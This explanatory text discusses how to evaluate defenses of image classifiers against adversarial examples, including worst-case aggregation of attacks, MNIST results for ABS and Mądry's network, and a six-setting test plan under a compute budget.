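An attacker looks for the weakest point, and random testing is bad at finding it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, while an attacker may be able to cause one on purpose.

When several attacks are tested in the same setting, the right measure is the worst case for each image. If two attacks each fool a network on 30% of the images, but not the same ones, the average robust accuracy is 70%. An attacker who tries both will succeed on 60% of the images, so the true robust accuracy is at most 40%.

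Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, ran about ten attacks per network and combined them in this way. With the L2 distance limited to 1.5, Mądry and colleagues' defended network kept at least 71% accuracy under every attack except the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves it closer to the original while checking only that the network's answer stays wrong. The Boundary Attack reduced accuracy to 37%, and all the attacks together reduced it to 35%.

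The best way to summarize results across datasets and networks depends on who chooses the setting. An average helps a researcher decide which method to develop further, but the worst case matters when an attacker can choose among several systems. If the retailer has three networks that screen uploads for banned products, with robust accuracies of 70%, 65% and 15%, the average is 50%. An attacker who can upload to any of them will pick the third and succeed 85% of the time. If the retailer has only one network, the attacker can't choose the setting, and the result from the most similar tested setting is more informative than the average or the worst case.

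A minimum also depends on how many settings the tester tried. The lowest of twelve results will usually be below the lowest of three for the same defense, so ranking papers by their worst result would penalize thorough testing. A new setting can also give a result below the minimum. If settings were random draws, the next one would be worse than all $n$ earlier ones with probability $1/(n+1)$, or one in seven after six settings. A paper should therefore report the result for each setting separately.

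### What small datasets are good for

Researchers still have good reasons to use MNIST. Experiments on it take little computation, so a tester can run attacks that would be impractical on photographs, such as the 10,000 restarts per image that Mosbach and colleagues used on MNIST. Exact verification, which proves that no permitted change can fool the network, is also more realistic there. Carlini and colleagues note that exact verification is often intractable even for modestly sized networks. Simple data also makes it easier to find out why a defense works. Carlini and Wagner traced one detector's success to the blank borders of MNIST's images, and Ding and colleagues made the digits grayer without changing much else.

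Schott and colleagues argued that even MNIST remained unsolved. By a solution they meant a network with at least 99% clean accuracy whose adversarial examples also look ambiguous to people. They compared Mądry and colleagues' network with their own design, called ABS (analysis by synthesis), which trains a separate image generator for each digit. Given a picture, it searches for the version of each digit that best reproduces it and chooses the digit with the best match. Binary ABS also rounds the pixels to black or white. The table gives the robust accuracy of five networks under three limits on the attacker:

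| Limit on the attacker | No defense | Rounding only | Mądry and colleagues | Binary ABS | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pixel by up to 0.3 (L-infinity) | 0% | 64% | 88% | 77% | 8% |
| L2 distance up to 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% | 39% | 80% |
| Up to 12 pixels, by any amount (L0) | 19% | 38% | 0% | 82% | 78% |

Mądry and colleagues' network had learned to resist only the first kind of attack. It resisted changes to a few pixels less well than the network with no defense. Carlini and colleagues would not call this a break, because Mądry and colleagues never claimed that the defense would resist such changes, but the result shows that the network had not solved MNIST.

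Which defense does better can also depend on the exact budget. Mądry and colleagues' network beats Binary ABS at 0.3, but Schott and colleagues report that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favored Binary ABS.

ABS also shows that a defense that works on MNIST may not work on other datasets. In a preliminary test on CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy was only 54%, so it was hardly usable even without an attacker. Schott and colleagues designed one attack specifically for ABS, but they admit that its structure prevents attackers from computing gradients directly, which might have given it an unfair advantage.

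### Does what fails on MNIST fail everywhere?

According to a popular maxim, a method that fails on MNIST won't work on anything. If that were true, a test that takes little compute could safely rule out bad defenses. The maxim has some support, since logit squeezing failed under strong attacks on MNIST and did no better on CIFAR-10 or Tiny ImageNet.

But defenses don't always do worse on harder datasets. Random spiking was slightly harmful on MNIST but helped on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the dropout detector caught more attacks on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Among larger datasets, Metasift failed on CIFAR-100 but worked on ImageNet-1K.

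The reason a defense fails on one dataset is a better guide to how it will do on others than the failure alone. If a defense only hides gradients and an attack gets around this on MNIST, the same attack will probably work on photographs. If the defense fails because the dataset lacks something it needs, such as color or enough images per class, it may work on datasets that have it.

MNIST can still be useful as a filter. Suppose one in five new defenses works on photographs, and 80% of those pass a test on MNIST, as do 40% of the rest. (These numbers are also invented.) A defense that passes then has a 33% chance of working on photographs, and one that fails has an 8% chance. Dropping every defense that fails would save a lot of computing, but it would also discard a fifth of those that work on photographs.

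### Harder datasets or more varied ones?

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner advised testing defenses on more than MNIST. They considered CIFAR-10 a reasonable test at the time but thought researchers might need harder datasets, such as ImageNet, as defenses improved. They also recommended testing against strong attacks and adaptive attacks, reporting false alarms as well as detections, and releasing code. Seven of the ten defenses they examined had no public code, even after they contacted the inventors.

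Abad and colleagues consider the variety of tests more important than their difficulty or number. They recommend datasets of different complexity, networks from different families, and a mixture of old and new attacks. They also recommend attacks that are hard to notice in different ways, such as in the pixels or in the network's internal values.

The arithmetic supports Abad and colleagues' preference for varied tests, because variety lowers $\rho$ and each test then adds more information. A sequence of ever harder datasets also assumes that difficulty is a single scale, which Metasift's results contradict. But Carlini and Wagner's advice on attacks has to come first, because varied settings help little if the attack is too weak to reveal a failure. And when everything changes at once, as in Mądry and colleagues' tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, nobody can tell which change mattered.

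### Six settings on a limited budget

A developer who can afford six settings needs some that differ in only one respect and some that are very different. For a defense against adversarial examples that the retailer might use, one reasonable choice is:

| Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | exhaustive attacks and, if possible, exact verification |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | development, tuning and comparison with published results |
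| CIFAR-10, ViT | a change of network |
| ImageNet-1K, ResNet | a change of data |
| ImageNet-1K, ViT | both changes together |
| Product photographs, ViT | final test, with no further tuning |

The four middle settings pair each of two datasets with each of two networks, so comparing them can measure the interaction between data and network. Suppose robust accuracy is 50% with the ResNet on CIFAR-10, 45% with the ViT on CIFAR-10, and 35% with the ResNet on ImageNet-1K. If the two losses added up, the ViT on ImageNet-1K would score 30%. A score of 10% would mean the interaction lowered accuracy by another 20 points, which no test that changed only one thing could have found. The perturbation budget should be the same in all four settings, for example 4/255. The comparison is still imperfect, because a ViT needs smaller patches for CIFAR-10's tiny images.

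Before the first run, the developer should write down what the attacker knows and may change, and what counts as success for the defense. One possible standard is a robust accuracy at least 10 points above the best existing defense, while losing no more than 5 points of clean accuracy. A run that exceeds the time limit should count as a failure. Abad and colleagues add that every defense in a comparison should get the same amount of tuning. Each defended network should also use the same random seeds as the networks it is compared to, as in *Memory or a Clock?*, so that luck in the starting parameters affects them all equally.

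The attacks should include at least one that the developer has adapted to the defense and one that doesn't use gradients. Carlini and colleagues suggest some simple checks. Doubling the number of attack steps should not lower accuracy further, and a larger budget should never raise it. At an L-infinity budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any picture solid gray, so if the network still does better than guessing, the attack isn't working properly.

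The paper should then report the results for all six settings, including failures. For each setting, it should give the clean accuracy, the robust accuracy at several budgets, and the spread between repeated runs, which was wide for many backdoor defenses. Abad and colleagues also ask for the defended network's running time compared with that of an undefended network on the same hardware, and for the effect of the defense when there is no attack.

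If the defense succeeds in all six settings, only five of the results count as evidence, because the developer tuned it on the second setting. Five independent successes would still allow a failure rate of up to 45%, and with $\rho = 0.2$ the limit is about 66%. The developer could fairly claim that the defense works in these six settings and is worth trying in similar ones, but not that it works in general.

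Even this modest plan takes a lot of computing. Comparing the new defense with the best existing one and with no defense, three times in each setting, requires training 54 networks. Abad and colleagues' 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each. At that rate, 54 runs would take a little over three days. But that average includes many quick runs on small images. Kannan and colleagues' cluster spent about six days on a single ImageNet network.

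Failed runs also use computing time. Abad and colleagues' reported experiments used about 78% of their computing credits, and the whole study used up a year's allocation for two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. They propose a public list of baseline results so that researchers don't have to repeat the same comparisons. A developer who still doesn't have enough computing time for the full plan could download undefended networks instead of training them, and train each defended network on ImageNet-1K only once. A single run wouldn't show how much the ImageNet-1K results vary between seeds, but skipping that dataset would leave the developer with no evidence about large images.
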